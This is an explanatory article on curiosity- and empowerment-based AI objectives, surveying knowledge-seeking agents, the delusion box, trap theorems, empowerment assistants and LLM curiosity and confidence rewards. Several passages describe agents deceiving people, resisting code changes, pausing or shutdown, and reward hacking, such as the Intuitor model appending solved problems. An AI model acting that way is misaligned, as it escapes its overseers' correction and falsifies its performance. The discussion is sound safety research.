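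Designers can also let the robot explore in a simulator, where falls do no damage. But the real building will differ from the simulated one, and a novelty bonus that is still active there will reward the robot for investigating the differences.

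## Would an agent driven only by curiosity be safe?

An agent driven only by curiosity would probably not be safe. A drive to learn gives it no reason to avoid experiments that harm people, and may not even keep the agent itself out of danger. Removing the task reward does end the conflict between curiosity and the task, and in theory curiosity is unusually hard to satisfy by cheating.

### An agent that only wants to learn

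The theory builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler programs, and discards those that contradict what it has observed. No real computer could run it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removes the reward from this model because a reward needs a "teacher" to define it. The resulting agent's only goal is to explore its world completely.

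Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define the agent's utility as

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments that are still consistent with it. The agent gets more utility by ruling out more environments. It counts this utility only at a fixed distance into the future, so it will put up with a dull stretch if it knows more at the end.

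Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to four kinds of room it could be in. Looking at the wall would rule out none of them, so its utility would stay at −1. Looking in the drawer would rule out two, for a utility of −0.5. The cupboard's contents differ in all four, so looking there would rule out three, for a utility of −0.25. The robot opens the cupboard because that gives the highest utility.

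Measuring learning by how many programs an observation rules out works only if nothing in the world is random. Each coin toss rules out the programs that predicted the other side, so ten tosses look like a lot of learning. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent might stare at a television showing static forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by having the agent maximise expected information gain, the quantity that some exploration bonuses approximate. For a single observation e, it is

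Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, ν(e) is the probability of e in that environment, and ξ(e) is the weighted average of those probabilities over all the environments. If every environment gives e the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, so a screen that it knows to be random doesn't hold its attention.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes as a further strength that the 2013 agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The paper also shows that this theory is far from engineering, because a program can get arbitrarily close to such an agent's choices by computing for longer, but it can't determine when its answer is final.

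### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do if they could control their own senses. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to show it anything. For example, a robot that can tape a picture over its own camera has a crude delusion box.

They also considered what happens when the agent's code is part of the world, so that something in the world can overwrite it:

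| Agent | What it gets utility for | What it does with the box | What it does if its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to the maximum | Acts purely to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal | Fakes those observations | May look for a safe place first, then fake them |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Shows itself something predictable | Tries to survive, but can't see threats while using the box |
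| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently | Protects itself so that it can go on learning |

The other three agents have a strong incentive to use the box. The reward-seeker uses it once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeker may use the box at a much lower probability, because it prefers to reach its goal early. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%, is enough.

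The knowledge-seeking agent resists using the box to fake its observations because it already knows what it has told the box to display. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. He suspected that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial motive with this property.

The result is weaker than it may sound. Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker assumes that it already knows how its world works, though they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. Their paper also uses the 2011 definition, and Orseau concedes one could call an addiction to static a kind of self-delusion.

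Designers can also discourage self-deception without giving up on tasks. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues for calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot whose utility depends on the room being clean would then gain nothing from a picture of a clean room, provided its model is accurate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what it should value, and constrains its actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

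Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But safety also depends on what the agent is designed to do. A knowledge-seeker has no reason to deceive its own sensors, but it may have good reason to deceive people, for example if lying would get it into a laboratory. It also stays interested in everything in the outside world, including people, whereas a reward-seeker with a delusion box cares about the outside world only as a source of threats.

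### Why trying everything is dangerous

Curiosity may also be dangerous for the agent itself. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and prove a rather bleak theorem.

The theorem concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This is a fairly modest standard, because even a robot at the bottom of a pit meets it if no action available there would earn more reward. The theorem states that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose all recurring opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction,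 the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.
- No course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.
- The agent lives one continuous life, with no resets.

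To illustrate the proof, suppose a robot has pressed a red button 50 times and nothing good has happened. Everything it has seen is consistent with a computable environment in which the 51st press brings maximal reward forever, so it could be in that environment. If it never pressed the button again, its behaviour there would fall short of optimal. It therefore has to press again, and the same reasoning then applies to the 52nd press. If each press has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

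A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. The stronger theorem applies to Inq, an agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq seeks reward, but the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, and when it explores, it behaves like a knowledge-seeker.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to an agent that wants only knowledge, because the proof relies on the possibility of a large reward. Orseau and colleagues show that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since it would learn little more inside one. But an agent can avoid only the traps it expects. Suppose a knowledge-seeking robot thinks there is a 1% chance that a door leads to a bottomless pit, and otherwise expects to learn 20 bits behind it. On average, it expects to learn about 19.8 bits by going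 through, so it will do so if it expects to learn only five bits in the rest of the building.

The theorem also applies to any other event that would show up in the agent's record of actions and observations, such as the robot burning down its owner's house. An agent that tries everything will eventually try that, unless it first loses the opportunity.

None of this shows how soon a disaster would happen, and designers can avoid the theorem by accepting a lower standard than asymptotic optimality. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may at some point decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

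### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent leave exploration to someone who knows the dangers. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. For the proof, they assume that Mentee doesn't plan too far ahead and that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers.

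Cohen and colleagues say that a mentor who simply vetoes dangerous actions is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But people often stay safe by sticking to what they know, and they may not recognise an unfamiliar plan as dangerous when an agent proposes it.

Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, two other exploring agents and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into a trap.

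Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and a mistaken belief can still lead the agent into a trap while it pursues reward. Mentee is also not driven only by curiosity, because its curiosity determines when it asks for help and the mentor chooses what to try.

### Would a curious AI spare people?

In July 2023, Elon Musk argued that curiosity would make advanced AI safe for humanity. His new company, xAI, would build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) reports his argument that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because people are much more interesting than their absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thought this was better than programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

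Jürgen Schmidhuber, who pioneered artificial curiosity, has said in talks and interviews that he expects advanced AIs to be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understand both.

With its unstated steps filled in, Musk's argument seems to need four premises:

1. Developers can build an AI that cares about understanding the universe above all else.
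2. Such an AI would find people more interesting than anything it could put in their place.
3. It would stay interested.
4. The best way to satisfy its interest would be to let people live freely and well.

The argument is partly right, because an agent that wants to learn has a reason not to destroy things it hasn't studied yet. But this protects them only until the agent has studied or copied them.

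The fourth premise is the weakest. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a comparison group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then continue its research in simulations.

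An AI rewarded only for expected information gain has no reason to avoid causing harm. Suppose it thinks a new drug is equally likely to kill or cure a patient. Giving someone the drug and watching the result gives it an expected reward of one bit, and nothing is subtracted if the patient dies. If the AI is already 99% sure that the drug kills, the expected reward is only 0.08 bits. The experiment becomes less attractive because the result is predictable, regardless of the harm to the patient. Human scientists face similar temptations, but they usually care about other things, and ethics committees can stop them.

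The third premise is doubtful too, because curiosity about something fades as an agent learns about it. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Similarly, an AI might learn 100 bits from a city in the first year and then half as much each year as the year before, while a particle accelerator on the same land would yield a steady ten bits a year. By the fifth year the city would yield only 6.25 bits, and the AI would prefer the accelerator.

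The best defence of the premise is that people keep inventing things, so there will always be more to learn about them. But this gives the AI a reason to value people's unpredictability, not their welfare. It might start a war if peaceful societies turned out to be easier to predict.

The second premise depends on what "interesting" means. People are probably more complex than moon rocks, but Alexander points out that random noise is more complex than people by some measures, so an AI using such a measure might replace people with noise. The 2013 knowledge-seeker wouldn't do this, since it learns nothing from noise. After a thousand years of studying humans, though, it could prefer something else complicated, such as Alexander's intelligent lizard-people. It might also be curious only about the least predictable parts of people, perhaps how their fingerprints form.

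### Building curiosity on purpose

An agent trained to be curious may not be driven by curiosity, because training selects for behaviour that looks curious, and other motives can produce the same behaviour. Alexander describes an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons, but might actually want to be certain about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, which would leave no atoms to be uncertain about.

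An agent that wants to learn and an agent that wants to have nothing left to learn can behave the same way in training and in opposite ways later. The second resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, which makes its observations predictable instead of learning to predict them. Orseau's mathematics clearly separates the two goals, but nobody can simply write his formula into a language model.

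Musk also feared that an AI with a programmed morality could flip to the opposite of what its developers intended. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens. He adds that if it did, an AI trained to be curious could flip too, and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

By 2025, Musk's "truth-seeking" plan had run into a more basic difficulty. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that after xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". When changing its instructions didn't solve the problem, he proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data.

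The episode shows that asking a model to seek the truth doesn't make truth its final goal. According to the supplement, cleaner data probably wouldn't change this. The episode doesn't test whether curiosity is safe, since an AI that is too eager to please hardly puts truth first. The supplement also argues that a superintelligence that did value truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

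### What a knowledge-seeker would want

Most capable agents have some reason to investigate their surroundings. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an agent must learn how the world works to predict and steer it, but can do so without valuing discovery for its own sake. A knowledge-seeker has discovery as its final goal and values everything else only as a means of learning.

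An agent driven only by curiosity has the same instrumental reasons as most other agents to avoid being switched off and to acquire energy and computing power. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also tries to stop anything from modifying its code, because a changed agent might choose less informative actions. They note that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", which could lead it to run fewer reckless experiments but also to try harder to keep people away from its code.

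A knowledge-seeking agent would also want better sensors and access to things people keep private, such as their homes and medical records. It may be especially drawn to these private things because it knows so little about them.

Under the assumptions that Cohen and colleagues use for agents like Inq, an agent has only a finite amount of information to gain, and it explores less often as it gains it. But that amount can still be enormous, and an agent that isn't penalized for using resources has a reason to pursue even tiny gains, like Bostrom's paperclip-maker.

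Alexander would instead build an AI that follows orders and, if people still want a curious one, order it to be curious. If it started dissecting people, someone could tell it to stop. An AI that was only curious would have no reason to obey that order unless obeying helped it learn more.

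## Can an agent be motivated by people's power instead of its own?

Designers can reward an agent for a person's empowerment (how much the person's actions can influence what happens next) instead of its own. The agent then helps by removing obstacles and keeping the person's options open, without having to work out what the person wants. This has worked in small simulated worlds and in a video game with human players. It can go wrong when the person wants to give up options, or when helping one person hinders another.

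The more common approach is *goal inference*, in which the agent watches what someone does, guesses their goal and helps them reach it. A wrong guess can leave the person worse off than no help would.

### Asimov's laws without words

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers argue about. Salge and Polani propose using quantities that a robot can calculate:

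- The person's empowerment stands in for safety. An injured person can do less, and a dead person has zero bits.
- The person's influence over the robot stands in for obedience. If the robot reliably carries out any of four commands, the person has two bits of influence over it. If it ignores her, she has none.
- The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-protection, because a broken robot can't do anything.

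Increasing a person's empowerment differs from minimising harm to her. A robot whose only goal is to prevent injuries might lock her in her bedroom to keep her off the stairs. If its goal is to increase her empowerment, it has a reason to leave the door open, because being able to reach four rooms instead of one raises her empowerment by two bits.

But bits are an odd unit for measuring safety. Suppose the person can reach two rooms safely, or four if the robot also opens the stairs. Two rooms give her one bit of empowerment, four give her two, and death gives her zero. A robot that maximised her average empowerment would therefore open the stairs as long as the chance of a fatal fall was below 50%. Salge and Polani don't claim that their measures are a complete ethics for robots, and they support the idea only with proof-of-principle scenarios.

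### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added human empowerment to an ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the agent's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight given to that estimate. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. Opening B and C empowers the person as much as opening all four. The robot needs to know which doors she fits through, but not where she is going.

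In their first test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
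| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. The empowerment-based assistant avoided this problem but helped more slowly. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

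They also tested the idea with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" program could override the player's inputs but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers used a rough substitute, giving the copilot a larger bonus the more the craft's final position varied across ten random simulated flights. Each person played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that had no bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

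Players found that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher on average with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft while taking away some of their control over the side thrusters. The study shows that a crude version of the reward can help real people with a task where stability matters, but it doesn't clearly show that they felt more in control.

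### Measuring what a person's choices change

Simulating random futures works less well as the world gets more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use *effective empowerment*, the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action in state sₜ, s⁺ is the state at a random later time, and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary empowerment considers the most influence a person could have. This version considers the influence of the choices she actually makes.

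To estimate it, they train two predictors of the future, only one of which knows the person's latest action. The assistant's reward increases with how much knowing the action improves the prediction. In one kitchen of the cooking game *Overcooked*, this led the assistant to wait until the simulated cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another onion itself, although a second pot was already nearly full.

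| *Overcooked* kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method had the highest score in every kitchen, and the older empowerment method never beat an assistant that acted at random. The cook was a program trained by imitation, and Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people.

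They also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. For a given β, quadrupling E doubles the lower bound on J. The proof assumes a long enough horizon, a world in which the person can eventually reach every state, and possible goals spread evenly over all the states. Because J is an average over all those goals, the theorem guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

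### Language models that leave decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language-model assistants that complete people's text, such as code. If a model can easily predict what someone will type next, typing it gives that person little influence over the result. The method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the person has a real choice.

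It does this by choosing the longest completion whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The total probability is 0.81 after three words and 0.32 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the person.

The training data is text people have already written, so nobody has to label what they were trying to achieve. But predictable text can still be important. A command that deletes old files may be easy to predict at the end of a program, but the programmer may still want to decide for herself whether to delete them.

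### Power as the ability to reach goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham argue that an information-based measure leaves out much of what people mean by power. It doesn't account for the mistakes people make or what they expect others to do. Their alternative, introduced in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), measures how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive such a measure from a list of desirable properties.

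For each possible goal g, the agent estimates C_g, the probability that the person would attain it if she tried, with later success counting for less. Her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. With their suggested value of 2, and ignoring delays, someone who can certainly attain any of four goals has two bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time at each, she has zero.

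The agent then combines the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with two bits each have a combined power of one bit. If one has four bits and the other has none, their combined power is about −0.09 bits, so the agent prefers the equal split. The agent also looks ahead and prefers futures in which power stays steady and predictable.

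Heitzig and Potham work out what an agent with this objective would probably do in several simple situations:

- It would limit the number of options. Suppose a person's odds of choosing the option she wants over any particular other one are about 7.4 to 1. The best menu has about six options, from which she picks correctly 60% of the time. With 50 options, she would do so only 13% of the time. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.
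- It would ask for confirmation. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and delays cost little, it would ask once before carrying out an irreversible order.
- It would make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.
- It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help.

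The last result raises a safety concern, because an agent that values only people's power can still have an instrumental reason to protect itself. This agent may also refuse to be paused if it thinks people depend on it heavily, so it would be harder to stop if it overestimated its usefulness. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people coordinate. They suggest penalising such deception and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach. So far, the evidence for these behaviours comes from mathematics and toy models, not tests with people.

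### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that cares only about its user's power may take power away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

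| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. So the percentages include failures to help as well as active harm, and they don't show how often a bystander would be better off with no assistant.

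To explain the difference in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander offered less benefit. If that explanation is right, the empowerment-maximising assistant's lower figure depends partly on this simplification, and a more accurate model might give it more reason to freeze people.

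Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their own goals less often. A designer also has to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant needs information about what every bystander can do. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a way to weigh people against each other, but choosing ξ is still a value judgement.

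### When someone wants fewer options

Suppose a woman could pursue any of four careers but wants to sign a contract that commits her to running a bakery. Signing reduces her options from four to one, so her empowerment falls from two bits to zero. An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore has a reason to stop her from signing.

Similarly, when Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high in *Lunar Lander*, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. Having a child reduces a family's choice of holidays, so an assistant that tried to maximize people's options might stop them from having children, which nobody wants.

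A longer horizon helps if the commitment leads to more options later, as medical training might, but not if the woman prefers a life with fewer options.

Effective empowerment has a different problem. A choice can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about it, so if she is certain to choose the bakery, that choice is worth zero bits both before and after she signs. The assistant therefore has no reason to stop her or to help her. If it could make her equally likely to choose any of the four careers, her choice could be worth up to two bits.

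Heitzig and Potham's measure does better because it counts the ability to commit as a form of power. Say each career has a 60% chance of working out, but signing the contract would raise the bakery's chance to 90% and rule out the others. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, her power is

- 0.53 bits if the agent will never let her sign,
- 0.92 bits if it will let her sign whenever she wants, and
- −0.30 bits once she has signed.

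The agent therefore has a reason to promise to let her sign. But when she is about to sign, it would prefer to stop her, so the promise has to be binding.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an agent could gradually learn a person's goals and give those more weight. The woman's rejected careers would then count for less. This seems sensible, but it brings back some of the goal inference that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

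### Is empowerment almost enough?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes the much bigger claim that an advanced AI could serve people's long-term values without having to learn what they are, by increasing people's future empowerment. He argues that nearly everyone, whatever they value, would like more wealth, health, power and future options. The AI would first build up power on people's behalf, and they would later use it for whatever they cared about. It would still need a separate model of what people want in the short term, hence the "almost" in the title.

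The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that people want power mostly for the sake of other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that cares only about their power has a reason to stop them from ever spending it. For example, someone could spend $100 on dinner or invest it at 7% and have $197 in ten years. An AI that always looks ten years ahead will advise against dinner tonight and every night after. Byrnes worries that a powerful AI would go further and change people so that they no longer wanted dinner.

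Cannell replies that the AI could have a deadline. If it cares only about how much power people have in 2048, it won't mind how they use that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem he raised. But it doesn't help people get what they want before the deadline, and the AI could still change people before then if that made them more powerful. Cannell would deal with this by adding the model of short-term wants and a definition of "humanity" that limits how much the AI can alter people.

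The proposal relies heavily on these additions. How much an AI may change people is a question about values, and measuring their power doesn't answer it. Byrnes suspects that if the additions were good enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or even harmful.

They also disagree about whether the things people care about would survive. Cannell thinks that most human drives, including fun, grew out of empowerment, so a society that pursued power would keep much of what people value. Byrnes answers that a strong optimiser would look for cases where pursuing power does not preserve what people value. If automated contracts coordinated people better than trust does, an AI that maximised people's power might replace trust with contracts and remove people's desire for trust.

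No experiment has settled this, because the simulated people in these studies have no desires that an assistant could rewrite. Byrnes also doubts that training would produce exactly the intended motive, so he thinks designers should ask whether they would want the motive they actually get. He sees more promise in building an AI that wants people to flourish. Such an AI would often empower people as a means to that end, and it would have no general reason to stop them from using their power.

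## Do language-model agents show such drives?

Language-model agents sometimes act as if they were curious or wanted power, but there is little evidence so far that they pursue knowledge or power for its own sake. Calling a model "curious" can refer to a reward that developers added in training, to behaviour that nobody deliberately rewarded, or to a motive that an observer infers from what the model writes, and the evidence is different in each case.

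### Rewarding unlikely answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each answer only relative to the other answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, much like an agent that never finds a reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Models also tend to settle on one way of answering too early.

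Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to address this. They first tried counting how often the model had produced similar answers, but most answers ended up in the same few groups, so the counts were of little use. They then used the model's own probabilities:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

where q is the question, T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each token oₜ before producing it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, B is 0.69.

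The measure Dai and colleagues call curiosity is how unlikely the model's own answer was, not how surprising its observations were. Averaged over many answers, it roughly tracks how varied they are, so it is closer to the occupancy-seeker's reward for varied actions than to the reward for surprise that draws the robot to static.

The full reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1. A very unusual correct answer then earns 1.25, and a very unusual wrong answer earns −0.75. Without a cap, Dai and colleagues warn, the model might learn to write strange, poor answers just to collect the bonus.

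They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, and averaged its scores on four sets of maths problems:

| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 |
| Weight falls steadily | 48.7 |
| Weight falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The bonus helped only when it faded, and then it added just 2.4 points. Ordinary training with a reward for correct answers had already raised the score from 9.2 to 48.2.

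A second version of the method trains several value estimators and rewards the model where they disagree. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting this disagreement matches a bonus based on visit counts. The disagreement also fell during training, as such a bonus would. With 16 estimators, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6.

These scores can't show whether a model has become curious about anything besides maths. The best schedule also ends with a period that rewards only correct answers, so training gives the finished model little incentive to keep seeking unusual answers.

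### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used almost the opposite reward and did without an answer key. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for its own confidence, which they call *self-certainty*:

−(1/(T·|V|)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| · p(j | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁))

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and p is the probability the model gives to each next token j. Self-certainty is zero when the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, it is 0.74 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.33 bits if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

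This works only as far as confidence goes together with being right. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and compared Intuitor with GRPO, which did have the correct answers:

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (understanding code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
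| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor did slightly worse than the other model on maths and better on code, although neither had trained on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor learned to write out more of its reasoning because doing so made it more certain of what came next.

The model could also raise its confidence score in less useful ways. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the scores. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score. Its answers suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This resembles the familiarity-seeking robot that would stay in front of a blank wall.

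The problem did not appear when the scorer was the current model, which changed during training. But other versions of the idea still failed. Training collapsed when Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy or gave rewards at random. Maximising self-certainty directly, without GRPO's comparison between answers, led to reward hacking.

Dai and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. In their ordinary GRPO training, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. A reward for confidence would then no longer favour correct answers. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that Intuitor separated right from wrong answers better than GRPO did. Their main experiments used small models and fairly little data, so it isn't clear whether this advantage would last through much longer training.

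### Agents left without a task

A model might also show something like curiosity without a reward for it. (OMNI and MAGELLAN, which use language models to help choose an agent's goals, don't test this.) Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and observed what they did. Each agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator. Whenever it finished a response, the software started it again with its full history, for ten cycles in total. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

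| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent reviewed what it already knew about ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning signals. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but couldn't run it, so it traced the program's steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result".

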